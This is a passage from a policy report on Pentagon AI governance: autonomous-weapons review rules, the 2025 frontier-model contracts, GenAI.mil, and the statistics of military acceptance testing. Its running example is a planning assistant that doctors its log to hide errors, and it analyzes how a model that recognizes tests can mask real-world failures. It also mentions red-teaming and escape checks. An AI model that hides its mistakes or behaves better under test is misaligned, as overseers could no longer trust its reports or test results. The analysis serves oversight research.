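In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. If war broke out while the drone was waiting for its fielding review, the Army could use this route to send it out at once. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver paragraph lacks that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all such weapons. On a plain reading, the test requirements also still apply, because the waiver paragraph does not mention the part of the directive that contains them. But the senior officials would no longer have to verify the results before the drone went to war. The defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 requires the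 Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding the reviews are in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. Allen wrote in 2022 that no organization had even tried, and took this as perhaps the strongest proof of the process's rigor. His own examples suggest another explanation, that officers did not propose such weapons because they thought the policy forbade them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported in 2023 that officials had repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons after the revision, though one said that the process had started and that the details were classified. There is therefore no public example of the evidence that reviewers have accepted or refused.

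### The 2023 revision and the AI principles

The Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Horowitz described the 2023 changes as relatively minor clarifications. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new text did not radically change the policy, but considered it an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, mostly to explain the review process better. It added a flow chart and the working group, and split the duties of a defunct under secretary's post between two newer ones. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, points to a clearer distinction between AI and autonomy, and to an explicit requirement to review older weapons that gain autonomous functions.

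Some changes made approval easier. The exemption for defending bases now covers weapons that are away from the base and supervised over a network. Breaking Defense pointed out that such a weapon could still fire if the network went down, which might save lives in a missile attack or kill people if the system fired in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. A new exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the scope of this exemption depended heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it.

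For AI developers the most important addition is the Pentagon's AI ethical principles. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020 on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, and the directive now requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. There are five:

- Responsible: Pentagon staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
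- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: an AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses for as long as it is in service.
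- Governable: AI does its intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

"Governable" covers a good part of what alignment researchers work on. "Reliable" is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because users keep finding new uses for it and the department can test only the uses it has defined. The principles are also too general to test as written. The directive makes the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for turning them into "concrete, testable requirements", and the principles' value as a lever depends largely on how well those offices do this.

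### How much of this reaches a model developer

Directive 3000.09 places no duties on companies. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic has noted that it also doesn't bind government agencies outside the Defense Department, such as the CIA. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons.

These exclusions cover most known military uses of frontier models. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence of a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of its models. The table applies the 2023 text to some possible uses of a language model.

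| Use of the model | Testing under the directive | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling supply flights | No | No |
| Carrying out a cyberattack | No | No |
| Suggesting targets in planning software separate from any weapon | Probably not | No |
| Pointing out targets inside a weapon system, with an operator selecting each one | Yes | No |
| Selecting targets and firing without further operator input | Yes | Yes, unless exempt |

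The directive is hard to apply to planning software that suggests targets. It takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that people still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or the munition, although its wording fits any system that selects and engages targets, including the software that directs the drones. Just Security also finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action.

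The CSIS paper would extend the directive to any military AI agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That would close the gap, but it might also cover a flight-scheduling assistant when the cargo is bombs, and a rule that broad would be hard to enforce. A narrower rule could cover only software whose output includes targets.

Even then, a model that only suggests targets would be semi-autonomous at most, because an operator selects them. It would need testing but not senior review, the directive's most demanding procedure. NOTUS noted that Anthropic's Claude had reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people may have shared the work of checking them, but at that pace the quality of the model's suggestions still matters a great deal.

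If a language model became part of a weapon system, the program office would have good grounds to ask its developer for evidence. To analyze emergent behavior, the office would need the developer's findings about unexpected behavior and enough access to run its own tests, for example with false reports that an enemy might plant for the model to read. To satisfy the "traceable" principle, it would need documentation of the training data and methods. It would also need notice of each new model version and time to test it before the developer retired the old one. This request might affect developers most, because they replace their models so often.

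The requirement for rapid reprogramming could influence research the most. The Pentagon can't retrain a model that runs on the developer's servers, so the developer would have to help show that someone can correct unintended behavior quickly. This would be difficult for a company that did not understand why its model hid mistakes, although it might pass with a patch that stopped the behavior only in the tested cases.

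The directive gives the program office reasons to request this information, but the right to receive it has to come from the contract, and the default rules for commercial software favor the seller. The Pentagon has struggled to get such information before. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) recounts a 2006 GAO finding that the Army and Air Force lacked technical data rights they needed to maintain weapons including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance for its contracting officers on securing such rights in AI systems. But a frontier developer has less reason to hand over the details of its training than the F-22's makers had to share their data, because it has many other customers and the F-22 had no civilian market.

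A developer can also use the directive to hold the Pentagon to its own policy. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) cites the 2023 version and repeats its requirement for rigorous testing before the military uses AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to test anything. OpenAI says the clause holds the Pentagon to the policy as it stood at signing, even if the directive later changes, and that the company could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

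OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons under this contract because they run only in the cloud, and such a weapon would need a model on board. This argument is persuasive for the Army's drone with the jammed radio, but less so for the software that the CSIS paper describes, which would choose targets for many weapons over a network and could run in a data center.

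## The 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

In June and July 2025 the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, signed agreements with four frontier developers. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, the figure most headlines used, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each company at signing. The terms of the agreements remain unpublished.

### What the Pentagon ordered

OpenAI's award came first, on 16 June. According to the Pentagon's contract listing, the company was to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" is the military's word for back-office work such as personnel and finance. DefenseScoop reported that the listing included no further details about the capabilities or the missions.

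CDAO (2025) announced the other three awards on 14 July and said all four companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic system acts on its plans. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of an agent that can book vacation hotels with your credit card, where a generative model can suggest them. The planning assistant that edited its log would be an agent in this sense. Misalignment matters more in an agent than in a chatbot that drafts memos, because a person may not see each step before it takes effect.

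The CDAO used prototype OTAs. Federal records list all four as competitive awards, so a successful prototype could lead straight to a production contract.

### Ceilings and commitments

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under an agreement, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. Breaking Defense pointed out that the four awards would total $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option, which it did not have to do.

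HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an obligation of $1,999,998 for Anthropic, or 1% of the ceiling (*HQ08832590014*). It lists the same amount for Google (*HQ08832590013*) and for a company called AIQ Phase LLC (*HQ08832590015*). AIQ Phase is presumably the entity through which xAI signed, since the CDAO announced only three awards that day.

Those three records date from August 2025, so they can't show later payments. HigherGov's more recent record for OpenAI, *HQ08832590012*, shows that by 31 March 2026, nine months into the agreement, the Pentagon had extended it by a year, to June 2027, and increased its value by one dollar.

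The known obligations therefore come to about $8 million for all four companies. The Pentagon may have paid them more through other contracts, for example with the cloud providers that resell their models. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, one of the four agreements, had been canceled after a dispute over limits on how the military could use Claude.

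### What the parties said about safety

In its announcement, the CDAO praised frontier developers for addressing the benefits and risks of their technology. The announcement included no safety conditions, tests or criteria for accepting the prototypes.

Anthropic went into the most detail. It planned to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data, work with defense experts to anticipate hostile uses of AI, and exchange performance data and feedback from operations. It called its systems "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" and cited its "rigorous safety testing" and "strict usage policies". Interpretability and steerability are close to alignment, since they concern whether people can understand and direct a model. But Anthropic was describing what it already did, as a reason to buy Claude, and its statement does not show that the contract required any of it.

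OpenAI (2025) required the customer to keep every use consistent with OpenAI's usage policies. Its examples were health care for service members, data on programs and purchasing, and cyber defense. All but cyber defense are administrative, although the Pentagon's listing also covered warfighting.

Google and xAI wrote less about safety than Anthropic and OpenAI did. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) mostly described chips and cloud services, and mentioned "responsible AI solutions" only in passing. xAI (2025) promised custom models, engineers with security clearances and versions for classified networks, but did not discuss safety or testing.

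Outsiders can't tell whether any of the agreements required safety tests, incident reports or notice of new model versions. They also can't tell what a prototype had to achieve to count as a success.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, objected to the lack of visible testing. Some experimental and research contracts may not require test and evaluation or risk assessments, but Khlaaf thought these checks were especially necessary here because the CDAO intended the models for critical national security problems. She also argued that military systems had always required independent assessment of a supplier's claims as a core condition. Light testing is easier to defend for a prototype in a laboratory than for one that many people depend on.

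### The objections to Grok

xAI's award drew the most criticism, largely because of its timing. After an update on 7 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some of its responses, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025). FedScoop noted that the Pentagon announced the award just days after xAI formally apologized.

In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the xAI contract, objecting that Grok produced misinformation and antisemitic posts and did not appear to have the usual safety filters (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”*, 2025). She also suspected favoritism. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had recently worked for the government, and a former Pentagon contracting official said that the contract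 "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. Fortune (2025) had already pointed out that Katie Miller, the wife of a White House deputy chief of staff, was working for xAI.

Warren wanted answers to five questions by 24 September:

- Did officials discuss the contract with Musk while he worked for the government?
- Did DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Musk had led, review the contract?
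- What work would xAI do?
- How would the Pentagon use Grok?
- Who would be accountable if Grok caused operational or security failures?

No public reply is known. None of the five questions was about which tests Grok had passed, though a question about testing would have been the most useful way to find out whether the CDAO had looked at the model's behavior before buying it.

The episode is some evidence about how much a model's behavior affects a purchase. xAI's model failed publicly, xAI apologized, and the CDAO announced the award a week after the failure without mentioning it. The evidence is limited, because officials may have chosen xAI before the update, and the fault may have affected only the public version of Grok. Even so, the CDAO could have postponed the announcement until it could explain what xAI had fixed.

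### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its whole workforce access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the only model available at first. The launch was so abrupt that a senior Army official and others in the same office wondered whether the pop-up advertising it was a cyberattack, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*). Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using the platform immediately.

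Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users in mid-June. That is probably a misunderstanding, because CDAO reported later that month that 1.6 million people had used the platform at least once. They had sent "tens of millions of prompts" in six months, or between a dozen and about 60 each, so many of them can't have used it every day. They had also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. By September the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

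ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. The Department of War called the ChatGPT launch the "adoption phase" of the partnership it had established with OpenAI in 2025, so at least one of the four awards had led to a product for the whole department. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials had also planned to add Claude, but that the dispute with Anthropic prevented it.

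The known checks on these models mostly concern security. All three have clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official calls the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment for the model. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker might break in or the model might escape. Checking whether the model could escape overlaps with alignment research, because a model that tries to leave the system its operators put it in is a standard example of misalignment. No results are public, and nobody has described a comparable check on whether the models are honest with their users.

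OpenAI and the Pentagon began work on the military version of ChatGPT in February. In June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July, but it launched almost two months after that date. Seven months is much shorter than the five years that evaluators spent on Blacker, but still long enough for a frontier developer to release a newer model.

The Pentagon has also claimed that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact (CDAO, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The announcement gave no error rates with or without the search connection, so readers cannot check the claim.

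OpenAI also changed how it described its terms. In June 2025 it said that all uses must be consistent with its usage policies. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published in February, describes safeguards that promote "robustness and reliability" while "supporting all lawful uses". The contract behind the second statement may still contain limits, but OpenAI now presented the law, rather than its own policies, as the limit on use.

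Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. That makes accidents less likely to be lethal, but it means the test requirements of Directive 3000.09 don't apply to the platform.

### The awards compared with the companies' revenue

A $200 million ceiling over two years averages at most $100 million a year. The table compares that with annualized revenue, which is a company's recent sales scaled up to a full year.

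| Company and date | Annualized revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 1.0% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | about $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $81 billion | 0.1% |

The OpenAI figures come from Breaking Defense and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The first two Anthropic figures come from Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and the latest from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026). Anthropic was growing fast in 2025, so its mid-year share would have been higher than 1.1%. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the two companies' combined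 revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Two full awards would have been 0.2% of that.

Using actual sales instead of annualized figures, which can overstate a growing company's revenue, gives much the same result. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026) and OpenAI had $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). A quarter of the yearly maximum is $25 million, about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter and 0.25% of OpenAI's.

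The share is even smaller for Google, whose parent company earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The money probably mattered most to xAI, the youngest of the four companies.

These percentages assume the Pentagon spends the full amount. At its mid-2025 revenue rate, OpenAI took less than two hours to earn the $2 million that the Pentagon actually committed. At Anthropic's latest rate, even the full $200 million is less than one day's revenue. For both companies, these awards were worth much less than the 5% of extra market that Honeywell had considered too little to justify formal proofs.

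Anthropic's experience after losing its contract supports the same conclusion. Fortune wrote that the cancellation was "not a huge blow" to a company expecting at least $18 billion in revenue that year, and Anthropic's annualized revenue passed that figure within three months. The company clearly didn't need the money, though it might have grown even faster with the contract.

### Other reasons to want the awards

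The awards could still influence a developer if they led to something it valued more, such as access to classified work. OpenAI had focused on unclassified government uses, but after the award, in February 2026, it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company's classified agreement amends an existing contract, according to Rappler. If that contract is the 2025 award, a small prototype agreement was expanded to cover much more sensitive work. Anthropic is an exception, because Claude was running on classified networks through the software company Palantir before the CDAO chose Anthropic.

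Reputation is another motive. LexisNexis carried a report that large corporate customers often see high-stakes government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. The prices that developers accepted elsewhere in government suggest that they wanted a benefit other than immediate revenue. In August 2025 GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). The following month it announced that xAI would offer Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 per agency. A buyer that can give a supplier a good reputation or take it away has some influence even if it pays almost nothing.

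The companies may also hope for bigger contracts. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) suggested this motive, since the Pentagon was requesting billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems. Much of that money was for drones and other equipment that these four companies don't make. If the Pentagon paid one developer $20 a month for each of its 3 million personnel, the developer would receive $720 million a year. That is more than seven times the yearly maximum under a 2025 award, but only about 1.4% of OpenAI's current annualized revenue and 0.9% of Anthropic's.

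A contract of that size might pay for a good deal of safety work on a military version of a model, but it is less clear that other users would benefit. A defense official told Nextgov that ChatGPT Mil is "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". The official may have meant mainly that it runs on separate computers, but a developer that maintains a separate military version could meet a Pentagon requirement in that version without changing its commercial product.

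Having several suppliers also strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position. An official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid dependence on any one AI vendor. With three companies on the same portal, it can replace one that refuses its terms. The Pentagon used this advantage to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic, but it could also use it to insist on safety tests.

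## Military testing of language models, 2024 to 2026, and what it can show about alignment

The Pentagon can require a safety test for language models only if it has one that works. Between 2024 and 2026 it published a manual for testing AI, issued guidance on generative AI and had clinicians search medical chatbots for faults. But the manual does not cover language models, and the chatbot tests produced no public failure rates. In 2025 the Pentagon also removed most of the civilian staff from the office that oversees operational testing. Even with more staff, testers would find it hard to show that a model is aligned, because serious failures may be rare and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

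### The manual on testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing measures how well weapons destroy their targets and how well equipment survives attack.

As issued, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs marked "truck" or "launcher". It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. It therefore excludes frontier language models, which generate text and are usually trained partly by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the outputs a developer wants. The Pentagon promised to extend the manual once test procedures for these kinds of AI had matured. Since then, the defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 has required a framework for assessing AI models,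 and NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, has ordered new test methods.

The manual is still the best guide to what the Pentagon asks for when it tests AI thoroughly. One of its main safeguards is an independent test dataset, which is hidden from the developer and shares no examples with the developer's own data. The dataset must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. For the Army's launcher-hunting drone, testers might use photographs taken in weather that doesn't appear in the developer's data. Such a dataset makes it much harder for a developer to train a model just to pass the test.

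Testers also help write the contract so that they get access to the training data, the training methods and the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A contractor that built a vision system for one drone might agree to this, but a frontier developer would be more reluctant because the parameters are among its most valuable secrets.

Several of the required checks come close to testing alignment. Testers must measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, describe its emergent behavior, and find out whether users can predict what it will do and react when it does something unexpected. A thorough tester who ran these checks on the planning assistant might well find the doctored log.

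The standard measurements fit language models less well. Accuracy, precision (the share of a model's positive identifications that are correct) and recall (the share of real targets, such as launchers, that it finds) all need a known right answer. DefenseScoop (2024), reporting that the CDAO had engaged the data company Scale AI to develop a test framework for language models, explained that a model could give five broadly accurate answers whose meanings differ because of sentence structure. Scale planned to build hidden test datasets with the help of Pentagon insiders. The following year, *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, a slide presentation from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, still called test practices for these models immature and warned that aggregate scores reveal little about how a model behaves. CNAS (2025), a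 Washington think tank, added that a model with good technical scores may not perform well in operations.

The manual doesn't set a general pass mark. Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, reported in April 2026 that each service decides how many samples it needs and what counts as enough evidence. In his example, if the Air Force had certified a model that monitors aircraft engines, the Navy would not even have to read the results before testing the same model on ship turbines (Courtney 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). A developer could therefore face several sets of tests without knowing in advance what would satisfy any of them, much like vendors dealing with the Orange Book's evaluators.

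Testers also have little time. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth directed the CDAO to get vendors' latest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for purchases. According to Courtney, security authorization alone routinely takes three to six months. The memorandum also created a board that can waive requirements not found in a statute, presumably including parts of the test manual. In it, Hegseth declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though "alignment" may not have its technical meaning there.

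### Guidance on generative AI

The CDAO published separate guidance for generative AI two days after the manual took effect. *CDAO's GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a set of assessments and tools that project leaders can use to design and deploy these systems safely. The toolkit is useful to a team that wants to find problems, but the project leaders who apply it also want their projects to succeed.

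In February 2025 the Department of Defense issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, the department's instructions and manuals set out what it requires, while its guidebooks explain how to do it. A developer would have no duty to follow a guidebook unless its contract required it.

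*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a more recent instruction on software that AI helps to write. Since September 2026, Pentagon teams have had to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and review it as they would review code written by people. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams also record the models and versions they used, check performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards.

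This approach has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether the model is aligned, because the reviewer distrusts the output and checks it. This makes sense for code that can wait for review. It would protect less against an agent that rebooks a flight before anyone checks the booking, or against a flaw too subtle for the reviewer to notice.

The UK Ministry of Defence put more weight on governance in *JSP 936*, its 2024 directive on "dependable" AI. The directive, which covers AI in general, requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI, and requires project teams to assess ethical risks alongside safety. This makes it clearer who is answerable for a model, but the officers still need a test that can reveal whether the model hides its mistakes.

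### The medical red-teaming exercise

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The CDAO held a red-teaming exercise in spring 2024 and offered a cash bounty, according to OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. It worked with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, on the next exercise and announced the results in January 2025.

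More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advisory chatbot (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*). They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. Recruiting clinicians made sense because a nurse would probably notice if a summary left out a drug allergy, which a software engineer could easily miss.

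CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reported that the Pentagon expected to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors. This plan came closer to a purchasing requirement than any of the military's other work on language models in this period, because a vendor whose model repeated a known fault could lose a sale. The datasets would have to stay hidden from developers, though, who could otherwise train on them.

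The exercise provides weaker evidence about how safe the models were. The Pentagon did not publicly name the three models, report how each one performed, or say how many attempts participants made. 800 faults would be a failure rate of 10% if participants made 8,000 attempts, but 0.1% if they made 800,000. Even the true rate would be hard to interpret, because red-teamers look for faults far more than ordinary users do. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the exercise exposed biases that could affect military healthcare, but the exercise did not test, in either of the two uses, whether a model conceals its own errors while acting as an agent.

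*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes making such exercises routine. It calls for standard AI safety thresholds during procurement, red-teaming before deployment and further benchmarking while a model is in use. Unlike a list of 800 potential faults, a threshold would give the Pentagon grounds to refuse a model.

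### Cuts to the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to give the Defense Secretary and Congress an independent view of whether weapons work. The armed services run most of the tests. DOT&E, which also wrote the AI test manual, checks that the tests are well designed and that the data support the conclusions.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that no statute required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. It also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. A Pentagon spokesman said the change returned the office to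 its "statutory intent as an oversight body".

Counts of the civilian staff before the cut vary. A defense official put the number at 82 in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 civilian positions and had filled 106 of them. The positions listed by unit in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office has recovered some positions, but by any of these counts it is still much smaller than it was before the cut. It also lost between 100 and 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

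Funding fell much later than staffing. Congress gave Pentagon testing $336 million for fiscal year 2026, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, and negotiators from both chambers expressed concern about the staff cuts (report carried by ArcaMax). In April 2026 the Pentagon proposed a much larger cut in funding for the following fiscal year. The table gives the amounts, in millions of dollars, from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

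| Budget line | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The request would cut the total by two-thirds. The Pentagon still has some interest in testing, since it is also requesting $3.8 billion in the same document for a separate program in test science and technology, up from $305 million in 2025. But better test equipment doesn't replace an office that can tell Congress when a test was inadequate.

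Former officials disagreed about the cuts to the office. Greg Zacharias, its chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, argued that the services' own testers may lack the influence to get faults fixed, and that AI and complex software would increase the need for expert testers. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office in President Trump's first term, thought it could no longer meet its legal duties. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued the office but called it "burdensome" and thought that scaling it back might make some sense.

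A year later, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff reported taking on more programs, including some in fields they didn't know well, and they lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor stopped work. Much of this evidence comes from employees with an interest in a larger office, but the data on positions and programs support their account. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon had canceled or merged some of the programs no longer overseen, so the staff cuts can't explain the whole decline.

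The Pentagon's fastest purchases get the least oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of programs on a fast-track purchasing route, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs. Staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

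The public can also see less of the testing office's work. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers objected that the Pentagon had removed all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website. They asked for the cuts to be reversed and for the analysis behind them.

DOT&E mainly oversees weapon programs, so a larger staff would not necessarily have tested the chatbots on GenAI.mil. The cuts matter more for the manual, because the office that promised to extend it to generative AI now has fewer people. Meanwhile, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has proposed giving the office new duties in testing military AI.

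### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the Pentagon wants evidence that the planning assistant hides its errors in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Testers give it n tasks in which it could hide an error, and it hides none. If its true rate of hiding errors is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

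(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So the bound is approximately

p = 3/n

If an assistant completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above about 1%. They need 3,000 such trials to rule out rates above 0.1%, and about 30,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. If the assistant fails once in 30,000 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and testers would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

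If each prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, 20 million prompts on a platform as busy as GenAI.mil would lead to about 2,000 failures. Many of these would do little harm in office work, but even a much smaller number could be disastrous in software that suggests targets.

Computers can run 30,000 short tasks quickly, but checking the results may take longer. If an expert needed five minutes per log to decide whether the model had been honest, the checks would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full time for a month. Another AI model could do some of the grading, but testers would then have to measure how often it misses a failure.

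The trials also have to be independent. Testers might write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times, which makes 30,000 runs but not 30,000 independent trials, because runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between them. With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 2,750 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 0.11%, eleven times the target. If the assistant always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the runs would be worth just 300 trials.

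Repeated runs are still necessary because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. The researchers chose questions that some model had gotten wrong, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. The results still support running every scenario in an acceptance test several times and in several versions.

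### When a model recognizes the test

Now suppose that the assistant recognizes 90% of the trials as tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers run 3,000 trials and find no failures. About 2,700 of the trials would have shown no failures however the assistant behaves in real use, so only the other 300 give evidence about real use. The correct upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the testers would have calculated. The table extends the example.

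| Share of trials recognized | Informative trials out of 3,000 | Upper bound on failures in real use | Clean trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 60,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 99% | 30 | about 10% | 3 million |
| 100% | 0 | none | no number is enough |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent, and every unrecognized trial has the same chance of failure.
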